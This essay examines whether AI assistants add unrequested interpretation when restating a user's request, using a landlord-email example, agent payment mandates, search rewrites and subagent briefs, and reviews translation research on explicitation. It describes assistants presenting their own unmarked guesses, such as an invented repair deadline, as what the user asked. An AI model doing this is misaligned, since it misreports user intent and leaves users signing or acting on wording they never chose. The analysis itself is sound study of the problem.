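# Do Language Models Add Unrequested Interpretation When They Restate What a User Wants?

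## What it means to add interpretation to a request

An AI assistant built on a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) often restates a request in new words before acting on it. It may tell the user what it is about to do, turn a question into search terms, or write instructions for a second model that will do part of the work. A restatement can leave out something the user asked for or add something the user never said. Whether language models systematically add such content is an empirical question. Translation scholars have argued about a similar question since the 1980s, which is whether translators make texts more explicit than the originals.

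Added content matters most when the user is held responsible for it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a specification for purchases that AI agents make on a person's behalf. Version 0.1 covers purchases made while the buyer is away, such as concert tickets that have not yet gone on sale. The agent must first repeat back what it thinks it should buy. The buyer then signs an "Intent Mandate", a tamper-evident digital record that includes the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language. The merchant can later use this record as evidence in a dispute. If the buyer asked for seats close to the stage and the agent wrote "front section", the buyer has signed a request for the front section in the agent's wording.

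AP2's later *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has a buyer who will be absent from the purchase approve a set of constraints on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may run. The shopping agent still assembles the contents of the mandate after determining what the user wants, and the specification doesn't define how it determines that. The trusted screen can guarantee that users see what they sign, but it doesn't ensure that the constraints came from them.

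### Where an assistant restates a request

Most requests are less risky than a purchase. For example, a user might paste a draft into a chat window and write, "Can you shorten this email to my landlord? I don't want to sound angry." The draft complains about noise in the stairwell but doesn't mention a repair or a deadline.

The assistant might begin with a confirmation ("You'd like a shorter, calmer version") or a plan ("Cut the second paragraph, take out the capital letters, end with thanks"). Some programming tools make the plan a formal step. In xAI's *Plan Mode*, a coding agent explores the user's code and drafts a plan for approval before it edits anything. The agent can also enter this mode on its own when a task looks ambiguous. Users can at least see a confirmation or a plan and object to any part they didn't ask for, such as "end with thanks".

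Added interpretation is easier to miss in search queries. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the assistant typically rewrites a question into one or more queries when it uses an outside search provider. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a receptor on immune cells. The first query might be "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". The researcher mentioned neither immunotherapy nor a year. "Latest" makes a recent year a fair guess. The researcher may well have had immunotherapy in mind, but that term is narrower than "drugs".

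A restatement may also serve as a brief for another model. OpenAI's *Deep research* describes three steps in ChatGPT's research mode: an intermediate model clarifies what the user wants, an intermediate model then turns the request and the clarifications into a more detailed prompt, and a research model works from that prompt. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes helpers to which a coding assistant can delegate side tasks. Each helper works in a separate context and returns only a summary, so rewording can happen both when the assistant briefs the helper and when the helper reports back. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) found that such briefs often contain details absent from the user's request.

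Session summaries can also add interpretation. In long conversations, some systems use compaction, which replaces older turns with a summary to keep the conversation within the model's input limit. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which its model Claude writes the summary and developers can choose to keep recent turns word for word. If the landlord request is among the older turns, later steps have only the summary's version of it, which might be "user is drafting friendly correspondence with landlord". OpenAI offers a compaction feature whose output is encrypted and unreadable to humans, so users could not check it for additions.

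### Four kinds of content

Suppose the assistant hands the email to a second model with this brief: "The user wants a shorter version of an email to their landlord. It should not sound angry and should keep the two on good terms, so that the landlord makes the repair by Friday." The brief states everything with equal confidence, but some parts are much better supported than others.

Some of it follows from the user's own words. To say that words entail something is to say that they cannot be true unless it is true too. The user does not want to sound angry, has a landlord, and has an email addressed to that landlord. (Linguists would class the last two as presuppositions and keep them apart from entailments. For checking a restatement the difference hardly matters, since the user could not deny any of the three without taking back something they wrote.)

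A restatement that turns "Can you shorten this email?" into "The user wants this email shortened" contains words the user did not write, but it adds nothing to what any competent speaker would have heard. Read literally, the question is about ability, and "yes" answers it. The psychologist Herbert Clark (1979), in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, describes an English convention that lets speakers request an act by asking whether the hearer can do it. He also proposes that a reply of the kind the speaker expects must respond at least to the indirect request. "It's six" and "Yes, I can, it's six" both satisfy someone who asks "Can you tell me what time it is?" A bare "Yes, I can" implies that the hearer missed the request or is being deliberately unhelpful. Morgan (1978), in *Two types of convention in indirect speech acts*, calls this way of making requests a convention of usage. The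 words keep their literal meaning, but speakers customarily use them for a further purpose, so nobody has to work out the request afresh each time.

"Keep the two on good terms" is a plausible inference from the request, because people who worry about sounding angry to a landlord usually have to go on renting from that landlord. But the request does not guarantee it. The user could add "I'm moving out anyway, I just don't want this to look bad in court" without contradicting the original message. Philosophers call this property cancelability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example of a woman who answers "I have to work" when a man asks whether she is going to a party. She implies that she is not going, but she could have blocked that implication by adding that she might be able to leave early.

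Checking whether a user could cancel an implied meaning is a useful test for restatements, but it doesn't settle every case. A user who writes "can you shorten this" can cancel even the request itself by adding "I'm not asking you to do it, I only wonder whether you can". The request differs from the hope for good terms because it rests on custom. English speakers hear "can you shorten this" as a request unless something stops them, but no custom links "I don't want to sound angry" to any particular hope about the tenancy.

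The repair by Friday is an unsupported addition because there is no repair in the draft and no date in the message. A user would never think to rule it out, because they would have no reason to expect anyone to assume it.

Interpretations range from plausible to unsupported, with no sharp line between them. "Calm" is a nearly safe paraphrase of "not angry". "Friendly" adds more, and "apologetic" adds enough that the second model writes to the landlord as though the tenant had made the noise.

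### Why users leave things unsaid

A good restatement can contain more than the first two kinds of content. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of why ordinary talk goes beyond them. He held that people in conversation generally cooperate and expect each other to be truthful, relevant, clear and suitably informative. His maxim of Quantity covers informativeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, its two halves are to say as much as the exchange requires and to say no more than that.

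The second half explains why the landlord request is short. In a complete version, the user would specify that the result should still be an email, in the same language, to the same person, about the same noise, and that the assistant should not make up new complaints. The assistant could be expected to know all this already, and a human helper might wonder why the user had spelled it out.

A speaker can leave something out only if the hearer can infer it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grice held that a hearer works out what a speaker implies from the words, the cooperative principle, the context and background knowledge, and from the assumption that all of this is available to both of them. Clark similarly argues that "This soup needs salt" works as a request for the salt when both people know, for instance, that they are at dinner, that the speaker has just tasted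 the soup and that the salt is near the hearer. Clark adds that listeners identify a request partly by recognising the speaker's goals. The landlord request also depends on such knowledge. It does not specify which sentences of the draft matter, so an assistant must infer something about the user's purpose to decide what to cut.

Some inference is therefore part of obeying any request, but Grice's maxims do not determine which inference to make. Critics have shown that his style of reasoning also supports conclusions that people rarely draw. From "some athletes smoke", a hearer often concludes that not all do, because a speaker who knew that all did would have said so. By the same reasoning, the speaker would have said "several" if several athletes smoked, so the hearer should conclude that it is false that several do. Hardly anyone concludes this. The landlord case has the same problem.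 A user who wanted a friendly email could have asked for one, so perhaps this user wants a neutral one. That inference is as reasonable as the inference that the user wants to stay on good terms with the landlord.

Even the plain sentence "I don't want to sound angry" has two readings. The user may think the draft is too angry and want softer words, or may think the draft is fine but that cutting it will make it curt, and want the courtesies left in. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, stress that the same words can have several intended meanings. They also found that people rated models' answers as more relevant and of higher quality when a prompt had led the model to state the implied intent. That is a good reason not to treat every addition as a defect, although a high rating does not show that the model chose the reading the user meant.

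### Explicitation and implicitation

Translation research has terms for the difference between a text and its rewording. Becher (2011), in *Explicitation and implicitation in translation*, a doctoral thesis on English and German business texts, complains that scholars have investigated quite different things under the name "explicitation". He therefore starts by defining implicitness as "the non-verbalization of information that the addressee might be able to infer". Explicitness is putting such information into words. Explicitation occurs where a translation is more explicit than its source, and implicitation where it is less explicit.

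Becher discusses the English sentence "Theorists have tried two schemes", which a translator turned into a German sentence meaning "So far, two hypotheses have been worked with". The translation adds "so far", which an English reader could have inferred, and also leaves out the theorists, whom a German reader can infer.

The definitions can be applied to an assistant by treating the request as the source text and the restatement as the translation. "The user wants an edited email" is then an explicitation of "Can you shorten this email?", and "the user wants help with a letter" is an implicitation, at least if the second model can still recover the rest from the draft. The repair by Friday is neither, because nobody could have inferred it from the request, so it was never implicit there. A count of explicitations in Becher's sense would therefore miss it.

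Becher deliberately uses "might" in the definition because the information has to be inferable in principle, whether or not a particular reader infers it. Becher also chooses not to specify where the addressee infers it from, which could be the earlier text, the situation or general knowledge. With an assistant, somebody has to decide which of these sources count. In an example from OpenAI, a user who has previously told ChatGPT that they are vegan and live in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants they might like, and the assistant may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". The word "vegan" is an unsupported addition if only the message counts, but if the saved memory counts too, it is a plausible inference, and probably a welcome one unless the user is booking for somebody else.

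Finally, Becher's definitions compare two finished texts and don't cover how the second was produced. He limits them this way because a collection of translations shows only the product, so a researcher has to be careful about drawing conclusions about the process. Separately, he rejects the explicitation hypothesis, the claim that translating in itself makes texts more explicit, because even if translations did turn out more explicit than their sources, something else could be the cause. The same caution applies to models. An extra detail in a brief may come from an inference about the user or from a developer's instruction to write detailed briefs, and readers often can't tell which from the brief alone.

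### Added, right, marked

Complaints about a restatement tend to mix three questions that need different evidence. One is whether the restatement contains content that the request did not. An evaluator can answer this by comparing the two texts, after deciding what counts as the source and how to count added content.

Whether the added content was right depends on what the user meant, which may not be clear from the texts. Asking the user helps, but perhaps less than expected, because someone who reads "you want to stay on good terms with your landlord" may sincerely agree without having considered it before. Their agreement shows that they accept the goal now, but it is weaker evidence that the goal was part of the request.

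The remaining question is whether the assistant marked the content as its own inference. Compare "You want to stay on good terms with your landlord" with "I've assumed you want to stay on good terms with your landlord; if not, I can make this firmer." Both add the same assumption and are equally accurate, but the second lets the user see what to check. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide for developers, suggests instructing the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them, and flag them to the user. But when one model briefs another and mixes the user's words with its own guesses, a note in the final answer does not help the second model tell them apart.

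A restatement adds unrequested interpretation when it presents a plausible inference or an unsupported addition as part of what the user asked. By this definition, the sentence about good terms counts even if it is true, because it isn't marked as an inference. To correct it, the user must first notice that they didn't say it, and they have little reason to check when the guess is right.

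## The explicitation hypothesis and comparisons of translated with original texts

If models systematically add content, one possible cause is that rewording itself tends to make a text more explicit. In 1980 the Israeli scholar Gideon Toury described "an almost general tendency" for translators to put into words what the original leaves implicit, whatever the language, genre or period. Laviosa and Liu, in *Translation universals*, trace the idea from Toury to the linguist Shoshana Blum-Kulka, whose version later researchers set out to test.

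### What Blum-Kulka claimed

In *Shifts of cohesion and coherence in translation* (1986, reprinted in a 2004 reader), Blum-Kulka suggests that because translators must interpret a text before rewording it, the translation "might" be more redundant than its source. The redundancy can take the form of extra cohesion, the visible links between parts of a text, such as pronouns, repeated nouns and connectives like "therefore". The explicitation hypothesis is that cohesive explicitness rises from source to translation, beyond any rise "traceable to differences between the two linguistic and textual systems". Blum-Kulka regards this rise as inherent in translating.

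The hypothesis covers only added cohesive links, which makes it narrower than its name suggests. Suppose a source text reads "The lift was out of order. We took the stairs", and the translator writes "so we took the stairs". The hypothesis covers the added "so", a cohesive link that the reader could have inferred. It would not cover an added detail, such as that the stairs were steep.

The clause about differences between languages narrows the claim further. If writers in the target language usually join such sentences with a connective, a translator who adds one is only following normal usage. A test of the hypothesis therefore needs to estimate how much of the added explicitness comes from differences between the two languages, because only the rest supports the hypothesis.

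Blum-Kulka thought that language learners and amateur translators might follow the same strategy as professionals, as Mario Bisiada notes in *Universals of editing and translation*. Later researchers stopped restricting the hypothesis to cohesion. Becher rejects the hypothesis but thinks they were right to broaden it, since a tendency built into translating ought to affect more than connectives and pronouns.

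### Baker's universals and the comparable corpus

In 1993 the translation scholar Mona Baker made explicitation part of a larger search for universals of translation, features typical of translated text that are "not the result of interference from specific linguistic systems". Interference is carry-over from a particular language, such as English word order in a German translation. According to Laviosa and Liu, Baker's first list had six candidates, including tendencies to avoid repetitions found in the source and to overuse typical features of the target language. Kruger (2012), in *A corpus-based study of the mediation effect in translated and edited language*, gives the four names that became standard: explicitation, simplification, normalisation or conservatism (a preference for conventional wording), and levelling out (translations resemble each other more than original texts do).

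Baker also changed what researchers compare. Blum-Kulka's hypothesis concerns a translation and its source, whereas Baker proposed comparing translations into one language with original texts in that language of similar subject, period and length. With this kind of collection, called a comparable corpus, a researcher can count a feature by computer in millions of words without matching any sentence to its source.

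A comparable corpus, however, does not include the source texts. If the translations have more connectives than texts originally written in the same language, the translators may have added them or carried them over from the sources. Comparing an assistant's briefs with the messages people generally type would raise the same problem. The briefs might be fuller than those messages even if the assistant added nothing to what its own users wrote.

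### Klaudy's four types

In an encyclopedia article (1998, updated in 2008), the Hungarian scholar Kinga Klaudy sorted the reasons translators make texts more explicit into four types. Becher illustrates the types with his own examples.

Obligatory explicitation comes from grammar. English has one verb "to be" where Spanish has two, *ser* and *estar*, with slightly different meanings. A translator into Spanish has to pick one, and so gives the reader information that the English did not contain.

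Translators make optional explicitations for stylistic reasons. For example, English business writers call their employees "our people". The literal German translation, *unsere Leute*, is grammatical but awkward in a business text, so most translators write *unsere Mitarbeiter* ("our employees").

Pragmatic explicitation fills gaps in the reader's knowledge. Germans may know that *die Alster* is a lake in Hamburg, but most English readers do not, so a translator writes "the lake Alster".

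Blum-Kulka's hypothesis requires translation-inherent explicitation, which Klaudy attributes to "the nature of the translation process itself". Becher puts question marks in place of an example of this type, and observes that Klaudy offers none either, despite giving plenty for the other types.

The missing example is a problem for the hypothesis but perhaps doesn't refute it. An analyst can nearly always attribute a single added word to grammar, style or the reader's needs. An effect of translation itself might therefore be visible only across many texts, as additions that remain after accounting for all other causes. Few studies have managed to account for those causes, though the test depends on it.

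When someone rewords a request in the same language, obligatory explicitation mostly disappears, but the optional and pragmatic types remain. The optional type can arise from a change of style, as when an assistant turns a casual message into a formal brief. The pragmatic type can arise when the brief goes to a second model without access to the conversation, which may need an explanation of what "the draft" is.

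### Counting an optional "that"

Maeve Olohan and Mona Baker (2000) ran a large test on a comparable corpus, using the optional "that" in sentences such as "She told me (that) she's happy". They reasoned that translators do not consciously decide to include this "that" more often than other writers do, so a higher rate in translations would be evidence of "subliminal processes of explicitation".

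The translations they studied came from an early version of the Translational English Corpus, a collection of English translations from a range of languages. The originals were a sample of the British National Corpus with the same mix of genres, and each collection had about 3.5 million words. As Becher describes it, they searched both collections for "say" and "tell", discarded uses that could not take a "that"-clause ("tell a lie", "tell someone to go away"), and counted how often the rest had "that".

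| Verb | "That" used in translations | "That" used in original English |
|---|---|---|
| say | 50.2% | 23.7% |
| tell | 62.7% | 41.5% |

The translations included the optional "that" about twice as often as the originals after "say", and about one and a half times as often after "tell". Becher accepts that translated English uses the optional "that" more often, but he disputes the explanation.

Fiction made up 82% of the translations and newspaper text only 1%. The originals had the same mix, so this does not bias the comparison, but the result applies more to translated fiction than to translated English in general. Becher considers this a minor problem.

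He is more worried that Olohan and Baker did not disclose the source languages. A later version of the corpus includes translations from 24 languages, among them Arabic and Welsh. French and Italian require an equivalent of "that" after reporting verbs, and Spanish and Portuguese favour one. A translator who rendered every French *que* as "that" would contribute to this result without making any sentence more explicit than its source.

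Formality could also produce the pattern. English writers tend to leave out "that" in informal prose, so translators who write a little more formally than novelists will use it more. Baker herself had proposed this tendency as a universal of translation, which she called conservatism. Explicitation and conservatism both predict more uses of "that" in translations, so counting the word cannot show which is responsible.

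Even if explicitation were the right explanation, the result would be weak evidence about added meaning. Becher calls this "that" semantically empty, and "She told me she's happy" states the same facts with or without it. His definition of explicitness is broad enough to include grammatical information, but an assistant that wrote "that" in every such clause would not be adding any interpretation to what the user asked.

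### What the source texts add

Researchers need the source texts to check for carry-over. Dorothy Kenny (2005) used a collection of German fiction and its English translations, with about a million words in each language. German is convenient here because *dass*, its word for "that", is also optional after many reporting verbs.

Becher reports that Kenny found "that" after "say" in 42% of the cases where it was optional. Translators had added 51% of these, and the other 49% translated a German *dass*. In 21% of the cases without "that", the translator had dropped a *dass*. Kenny concluded that the overall tendency was towards explicitation.

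Becher objects that these percentages have different bases, and that a researcher should start from the German and measure how often translators drop *dass* when the source has it and how often they add "that" when it doesn't. Kenny's figures allow a rough estimate of both rates. Out of every 100 uses of "say", about 33 had a *dass* in the German, and translators dropped it in about 12 of them, or 37%. The other 67 or so had none, and translators added "that" in about 21, or 32%. Translators were therefore, if anything, slightly more likely to drop the word when it was there than to add it when it wasn't. The English texts still had more uses of "that" than the German had of *dass*, 42 against 33, because translators had about twice as many chances to add the word as to drop it.

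This calculation still does not allow for differences in style between the two languages. Becher imagines a pair of rules under which English style makes it easy to add "that" and hard to drop it. Translators who followed those rules would produce Kenny's pattern without any general tendency to be more explicit. He admits he has no idea whether English and German differ in this way.

Studies of other features have had mixed results. Puurtinen (2004) compared connectives in Finnish translations from English with those in original Finnish texts. Some were more common in the translations, others in the originals, and a few were about equally frequent. Puurtinen attributed part of the pattern to literal translation. Vilma Pápai (2004), however, found Hungarian translations from English more explicit than comparable Hungarian originals. She also expected scientific translations to be more explicit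 than literary ones, but the evidence did not support this. Her study is better evidence than a count of "that" because she also looked at added information and had the English sources, but it covers only one pair of languages in one direction.

### Becher's objections and Murtisari's reply

Becher thinks the explicitation hypothesis lacked justification even before anyone tested it. He says Blum-Kulka suggests that interpretation "might" make a translation more explicit and then hypothesizes that it does, without giving an argument. He argues that without an independent reason to expect the effect, even a strong correlation would not support the hypothesis.

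He borrows an illustration from a statistics textbook. In the Second World War, bombers were more accurate when more enemy fighters opposed them, because the clouds that kept fighters from finding the bombers also hid the bombers' targets. In translation, a preference for simplicity might similarly be an indirect cause of explicitness. Translators who simplify often resolve ambiguities, which makes the text more explicit.

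Becher also supports the simplification explanation with Occam's razor, the principle that an explanation should not assume more kinds of things than it needs. Translators with an urge to simplify would overuse optional and pragmatic explicitation, which Becher already accepts as real, so there would be no need to assume a separate, translation-inherent kind. Becher concedes, however, that this explanation has no more independent support than Blum-Kulka's hypothesis, so its only advantage is that it assumes less.

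He also complains that the hypothesis is vague. Blum-Kulka calls explicitation a "strategy" without specifying whether translators adopt it consciously. Olohan and Baker took it to be subconscious, while Linn Øverås seems to have assumed it was conscious. Researchers can therefore claim to test the same hypothesis while looking for different things.

Becher addresses an obvious candidate for the missing argument in a footnote. Readers understand more than a text states. Someone who reads "She lost her keys and slept in the car" will assume that she slept in the car because she had lost her keys. The translator makes the same inference, so the translator's understanding is more explicit than the sentence itself. It seems to follow that the translation will be more explicit too.

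Becher accepts all of this except the conclusion, which assumes that translators write down their understanding unchanged. But writers routinely leave out what a reader can infer, or make a point less directly to be polite. Whoever wrote the original sentence presumably also knew why the woman slept in the car, and still wrote "and". Becher sees no reason why translators would not do the same.

Similarly, a model may infer something without writing it. An assistant might infer that a tenant wants to stay on good terms with the landlord and still restate the request as "Shorten this email without making it sound angry". Researchers have to examine the restatements to find out whether models add interpretation, because testing what models infer would not show what they write.

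Translators may have reason to trim less than authors do, though. Bisiada, citing work by Anthony Pym, suggests that risk aversion guides translators more than it guides editors. He also quotes Becher's earlier remark that translators "avoid misunderstandings at all costs". A translator who expects to be blamed for a misreading has a motive to write "because". That would give the hypothesis some of the motivation Becher finds missing, but the hypothesis would then be about translators' working conditions, which vary, rather than about translation itself.

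Becher concludes that researchers should abandon the hypothesis in favour of Klaudy's asymmetry hypothesis, which compares explicitations in one direction of translation with implicitations in the other. Murtisari (2014), in *Response to Becher's Two Papers on the Explicitation Hypothesis*, credits him with pointing out problems of method but argues that he describes some of Blum-Kulka's concepts inaccurately. Murtisari considers it more urgent to settle what explicitation is.

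At least one of Becher's quotations gives grounds for a complaint of this kind. He quotes Blum-Kulka as postulating that explicitation "is a universal strategy", but Bisiada quotes the same passage with "might be" before those words. A conjecture needs less justification than a law, so the charge that Blum-Kulka gave no argument is somewhat weaker. The problem of rival explanations remains.

### Editing within one language

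If interpreting a text is enough to make the new version more explicit, other kinds of rewriting, such as editing, should have the same effect as translation. An editor also reads a text and rewords parts of it for an audience, but with no interference from a second language. Some scholars have therefore proposed that the universals of translation are "mediation universals", which editing would share. Studies of this proposal are the part of translation research closest to paraphrase.

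Margherita Ulrych and Amanda Murphy (2008) looked for such features in European Commission documents by comparing drafts by non-native speakers of English with the versions edited by native speakers. Phrases such as "in order to" were most common in the drafts, less common in the edited versions, and least common in the British National Corpus, which they treated as unmediated English. Bisiada points out that the British National Corpus consists mostly of published writing, which has also been edited. His objection also affects how to read Olohan and Baker's result, since their original English came from the same corpus, so editors had probably worked on both the translations and the originals.

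Kruger (2012) designed a more direct test with 1.2 million words of English, made up of translations from Afrikaans, professionally edited English texts, and the same English texts before editing. If mediation universals exist, the translated and edited texts should resemble each other and differ from the unedited ones. Her markers of explicitness included optional "that", full forms such as "do not" instead of "don't", and linking adverbials such as "however".

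She found almost no effect common to translation and editing. The translations differed consistently from the edited texts, which she took as some support for an effect specific to translation. She suggests that editing has less effect on explicitness because editors do not produce a new text. An assistant's restatement is closer to translation in that respect, because the model usually writes a new text. However, all the translations were from Afrikaans, so carry-over from that language could again explain part of the difference.

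In a later study, *The effects of editorial intervention*, Kruger compared edited English texts with their unedited versions and found that editing significantly affected markers of explicitness. Both results can be right, because editing might change a text measurably without making it resemble a translation. But the later result raised the possibility that editors, not translators, were responsible for some of the explicitness of published translations. To check this, a researcher would need translations from before and after editing.

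In a chapter of Hansen-Schirra, Czulo and Hofmann's *Empirical modelling of translation and interpreting* (2017), Bisiada studied German translations of 27 *Harvard Business Review* articles. He compared drafts obtained from a translation company with the edited versions published in the magazine's German sister publication. He also included 27 articles originally written in German for that publication.

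The optional *dass* appeared 17.5 times per 10,000 words in the draft translations, 17.4 times in the edited translations and 9.3 times in the German originals. The editors left it almost untouched, so the high rate came from the translators' drafts.

Bisiada takes the difference as evidence that translations are more explicit, but his other figures weaken that reading. Alternatives to *dass* were also somewhat more frequent in the translations. When the two counts are combined, *dass* appears in roughly 67% of the possible places in the drafts, 65% in the edited translations and 55% in the originals. A good part of the difference in how often *dass* appears therefore arises because the translated articles contain more clauses of this type, perhaps because the English articles did. Bisiada himself says the extra *dass* may be a sign of conservative style.

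His other markers of explicitness did not differ reliably between the three sets of texts. Linking adverbials, for example, occurred 9.2 times per 1,000 words in both versions of the translations and 8.5 times in the originals, a gap that was not statistically significant. These are all counts of small connecting words and constructions, so an editor could insert a claim the author never made without noticeably changing any of them.

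The editors' clearest changes were to shorten the average sentence from 18.0 words to 16.7, closer to the 15.9 of the German originals, and to make the vocabulary more varied. The magazine asks for simple language in its style guide, so the shorter sentences may reflect that instruction more than any general effect of rewording a text.

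## Translations compared with their sources in both directions

A connective such as "because" in a translation may come from the original or from the translator. To find out which, a researcher needs a parallel corpus. *Parallel Corpora* (Lefer, 2020) defines this as a collection of source texts aligned with their translations. Comparing the aligned texts also reveals words the translator left out, which a researcher couldn't detect from the translation alone. Translation scholars call such differences "shifts".

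A parallel corpus alone cannot show whether translators add words out of habit or because the languages differ. If Norwegian writers spell out more than English ones, a translator into Norwegian will add words to write normal Norwegian. Some researchers have therefore looked at translations in both directions. If a difference in style leads translators to add words when they translate into Norwegian, it should lead them to remove words when they translate into English.

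### Forty novels in English and Norwegian

*In Search of the Third Code* (Øverås, 1998) compared the first 50 sentences of each of 40 novels, 20 English and 20 Norwegian, with their published translations. This gave 1,000 source sentences in each direction. Øverås counted explicitations and implicitations, excluding changes that the rules of the target language required.

| Direction | Explicitations | Implicitations |
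|---|---|---|
| English to Norwegian | 347 | 149 |
| Norwegian to English | 248 | 76 |

Explicitations outnumbered implicitations in 33 of the 40 translations. Four had equal numbers of each, and three had more implicitations. The translators made between 1 and 42 explicitations in 50 sentences.

Øverås concluded that her results confirmed Blum-Kulka's explicitation hypothesis, and did so more strongly for translations into Norwegian. Whether the support is stronger in that direction depends on how one counts. Translators into Norwegian made more explicitations and more implicitations, and explicitations were 70% of their shifts, against 77% in the other direction. Becher asks how a tendency inherent in translating could be stronger in one direction, and suspects that differences between the languages are responsible. Those differences could explain the unequal totals, but it's harder to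 see how they could explain why explicitations outnumbered implicitations in both directions, a result Becher himself calls remarkable.

About two-thirds of the explicitations in each direction involved vocabulary rather than grammatical links, and some added a judgement or a motive. In one novel the wind "snuffles around the old pot lid", and in the Norwegian translation the lid is also battered. In the same translation "psychological damage" became "serious psychological damage". In another novel a husband complains that the courgettes taste of chlorine, and his wife then takes one and eats it. In the Norwegian she takes a bite and tastes it, so the translator has stated a motive that the original left the reader to guess. Øverås suggests that translators sometimes get carried away by their empathy with the text.

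These examples are much closer to unrequested interpretation than an optional "that" is, but they raise the question of what should count as explicitation. Øverås defines it as putting into words something the reader could recover from the surrounding text. Becher objects that she did not keep to this definition. His main example comes from a conversation between a mother and child, where Saint Patrick is the greatest saint in all of Ireland in the Norwegian but "is regarded as" the greatest in the English. The translation attributes to unnamed people a belief that the original states directly. Becher argues that the translator changed the claim rather than making explicit something implicit in the Norwegian.

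Øverås noticed the change in meaning herself and writes that it undermines the original's "atmosphere of unquestioned faith". But she found it hard to tell in general how far a shift affected meaning, so she included everything she perceived as explicitating. She also counted cases where a translator replaced an odd expression with a plainer one, reasoning that plain wording is easier to process. For example, one author wrote that people stood "in a frightened lump", and the translator changed this to "huddled together, scared".

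Other items in her count are explicitations, but of kinds that everyone accepts. When a Norwegian character fishes out "a Hobby", the translator writes "a Hobby cigarette", because English readers don't know the brand. Klaudy calls this pragmatic explicitation, and Becher says a test of Blum-Kulka's hypothesis should exclude it. Øverås knew that she could not always separate translators' habits from stylistic preferences. She had no large comparison of English and Norwegian style to draw on, and her informants often disagreed. She argued that doubtful cases do little harm if the researcher counts implicitations just as generously.

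That is a reasonable defence of comparing the two totals, provided that she noticed both kinds equally well. But she does not report how many of the 595 explicitations resemble the battered pot lid and how many resemble the cigarette, so a reader can't tell how often translators added meaning. Krüger (2014), in *Exploring the Interface Between Scientific and Technical Translation and Cognitive Linguistics*, later placed explicitation on a continuum between expansion and addition, and treated borderline cases separately. Someone checking an assistant's restatement would need a similar division. The Saint Patrick sentence may not be an explicitation, but a user would still want to know about that kind of change.

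### Why the count should start from the source

A researcher who starts from the translations can get a misleading result, even with the originals at hand. Kenny started from the translations when she studied "that" after "say", so her percentages for added and dropped words have different bases.

Becher proposes starting from German verbs such as *sagen* ("to say"). The researcher would collect every case where the translator used an English reporting verb followed by a clause, and discard those where English grammar or style calls for "that". If, in the remaining cases, translators added "that" more often than they dropped it, the researcher could speak of a general tendency towards explicitation.

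Comparing the number of additions with the number of omissions would be an improvement, but it is not quite enough. Kenny's translators made more additions than omissions largely because most of the German clauses had no *dass* to drop. A fair test would compare how often translators add the word when the German lacks it with how often they drop it when the German has it.

The exclusions are also a problem because someone has to decide where English style calls for "that". Checking translations in the opposite direction relies less on this judgement. If translators working from German into English add "that" only because English style calls for it, those working from English into German should drop it about as readily.

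### The asymmetry hypothesis

Klaudy's asymmetry hypothesis, in the version she and Krisztina Károly published in 2005, is that explicitations in one direction of translation are "not always counterbalanced by implicitations" in the other. They propose that translators prefer the more explicit option when they have a choice, and often fail to make the text more implicit when they could.

Becher explains the idea with two imaginary languages. Speakers of Ex put a connective in almost every sentence, while speakers of Im use one only when the sentence would otherwise be ambiguous. A translator from Im into Ex has to add many connectives, or readers may find the text incoherent. A translator from Ex into Im could remove as many, but has less reason to, because readers will understand the text anyway and at worst find it a little heavy. Additions into Ex will therefore outnumber omissions out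 of Ex, even though the difference between the languages is the same in both directions.

To test the hypothesis, a researcher has to count omissions as well as additions. Chen (2004) studied Chinese translations of English popular science and computing books. According to Becher, translators had added 42% of the connectives in the versions published in Taiwan and 29% in those published in mainland China. Chen did not count the English connectives that the translators had left out, so the Chinese texts could have lost more connectives than they gained.

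The comparison also has to match explicitations in one direction with implicitations in the other. Øverås's data contain 347 explicitations into Norwegian, compared with 76 implicitations out of Norwegian, and 248 explicitations into English, compared with 149 implicitations out of English. Both comparisons show the predicted asymmetry, with more explicitations than implicitations.

Three smaller tests, which Becher reviews, gave mixed results. Klaudy and Károly looked at 100 reporting verbs from each of three novels and their translations. The passage from Orwell's *1984* had 14 different verbs, and 79 of the 100 were "say". The Hungarian translator used 32 different verbs, such as the Hungarian for "ask" and "remark". Two Hungarian novels had 56 and 27 different verbs, and their English translations had 56 and 24. The translators into English could have simplified many of these to "said"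 but mostly didn't. But with only three authors and three translators, the pattern may reflect individual taste.

Klaudy also compared cases where English requires a word that Hungarian can leave out. In 100 sentences translated into English, the translator had to add a subject 50 times. In 100 sentences translated into Hungarian, the translator omitted a subject 47 times, although nothing in the grammar required it. Becher thinks the two figures are close because a Hungarian text full of unnecessary subjects sounds very awkward, so the translator had a good reason to remove them.

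Denturck's figures for causal connectives in literary translations between Dutch and French only partly support the hypothesis. As it predicts, translators from French into Dutch made 33.5% of the connectives more explicit, while translators from Dutch into French made only 22.5% of them less explicit. But translators from Dutch into French made just 12% more explicit, while translators from French into Dutch made 17% less explicit.

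The words "not always" allow for all these results, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Becher, who also complains of this, treats the hypothesis as a rough guide and tries to find out when the asymmetry occurs.

### Becher's business texts

Becher compared 16 English business texts and 27 German ones, about 21,200 words in each language, with their translations. Most were letters to shareholders from companies' annual reports. He chose them partly because translators tend to stay fairly close to the wording of such texts, which makes individual changes easier to find. He read all the texts several times and marked each shift by hand. He compared whole sentences so that information that only moved within a sentence, such as from an adjective to a later phrase, did not count as omitted.

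He found that translators replaced connectives as well as adding and omitting them. For example, a translator might replace the vague "and" with the German for "at the same time".

| What translators did with connectives | English to German | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Added one | 114 | 48 |
| Omitted one | 32 | 51 |
| Chose a more explicit one | 25 | 31 |
| Chose a less explicit one | 12 | 13 |

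The source texts are almost equally long in the two languages, so the counts are comparable across directions. Translators added 114 connectives when translating into German and omitted 51 when translating from it. They added 48 when translating into English and omitted 32 when translating from it. Both pairs of counts fit the asymmetry hypothesis.

Translators working from German into English omitted slightly more connectives than they added, so a study of that direction alone would have found no tendency to add them. Those working from English into German added more than three connectives for every one they omitted. Much of this difference probably comes from German style, since earlier research, including Becher's own, had found that German writers use more connectives than English writers.

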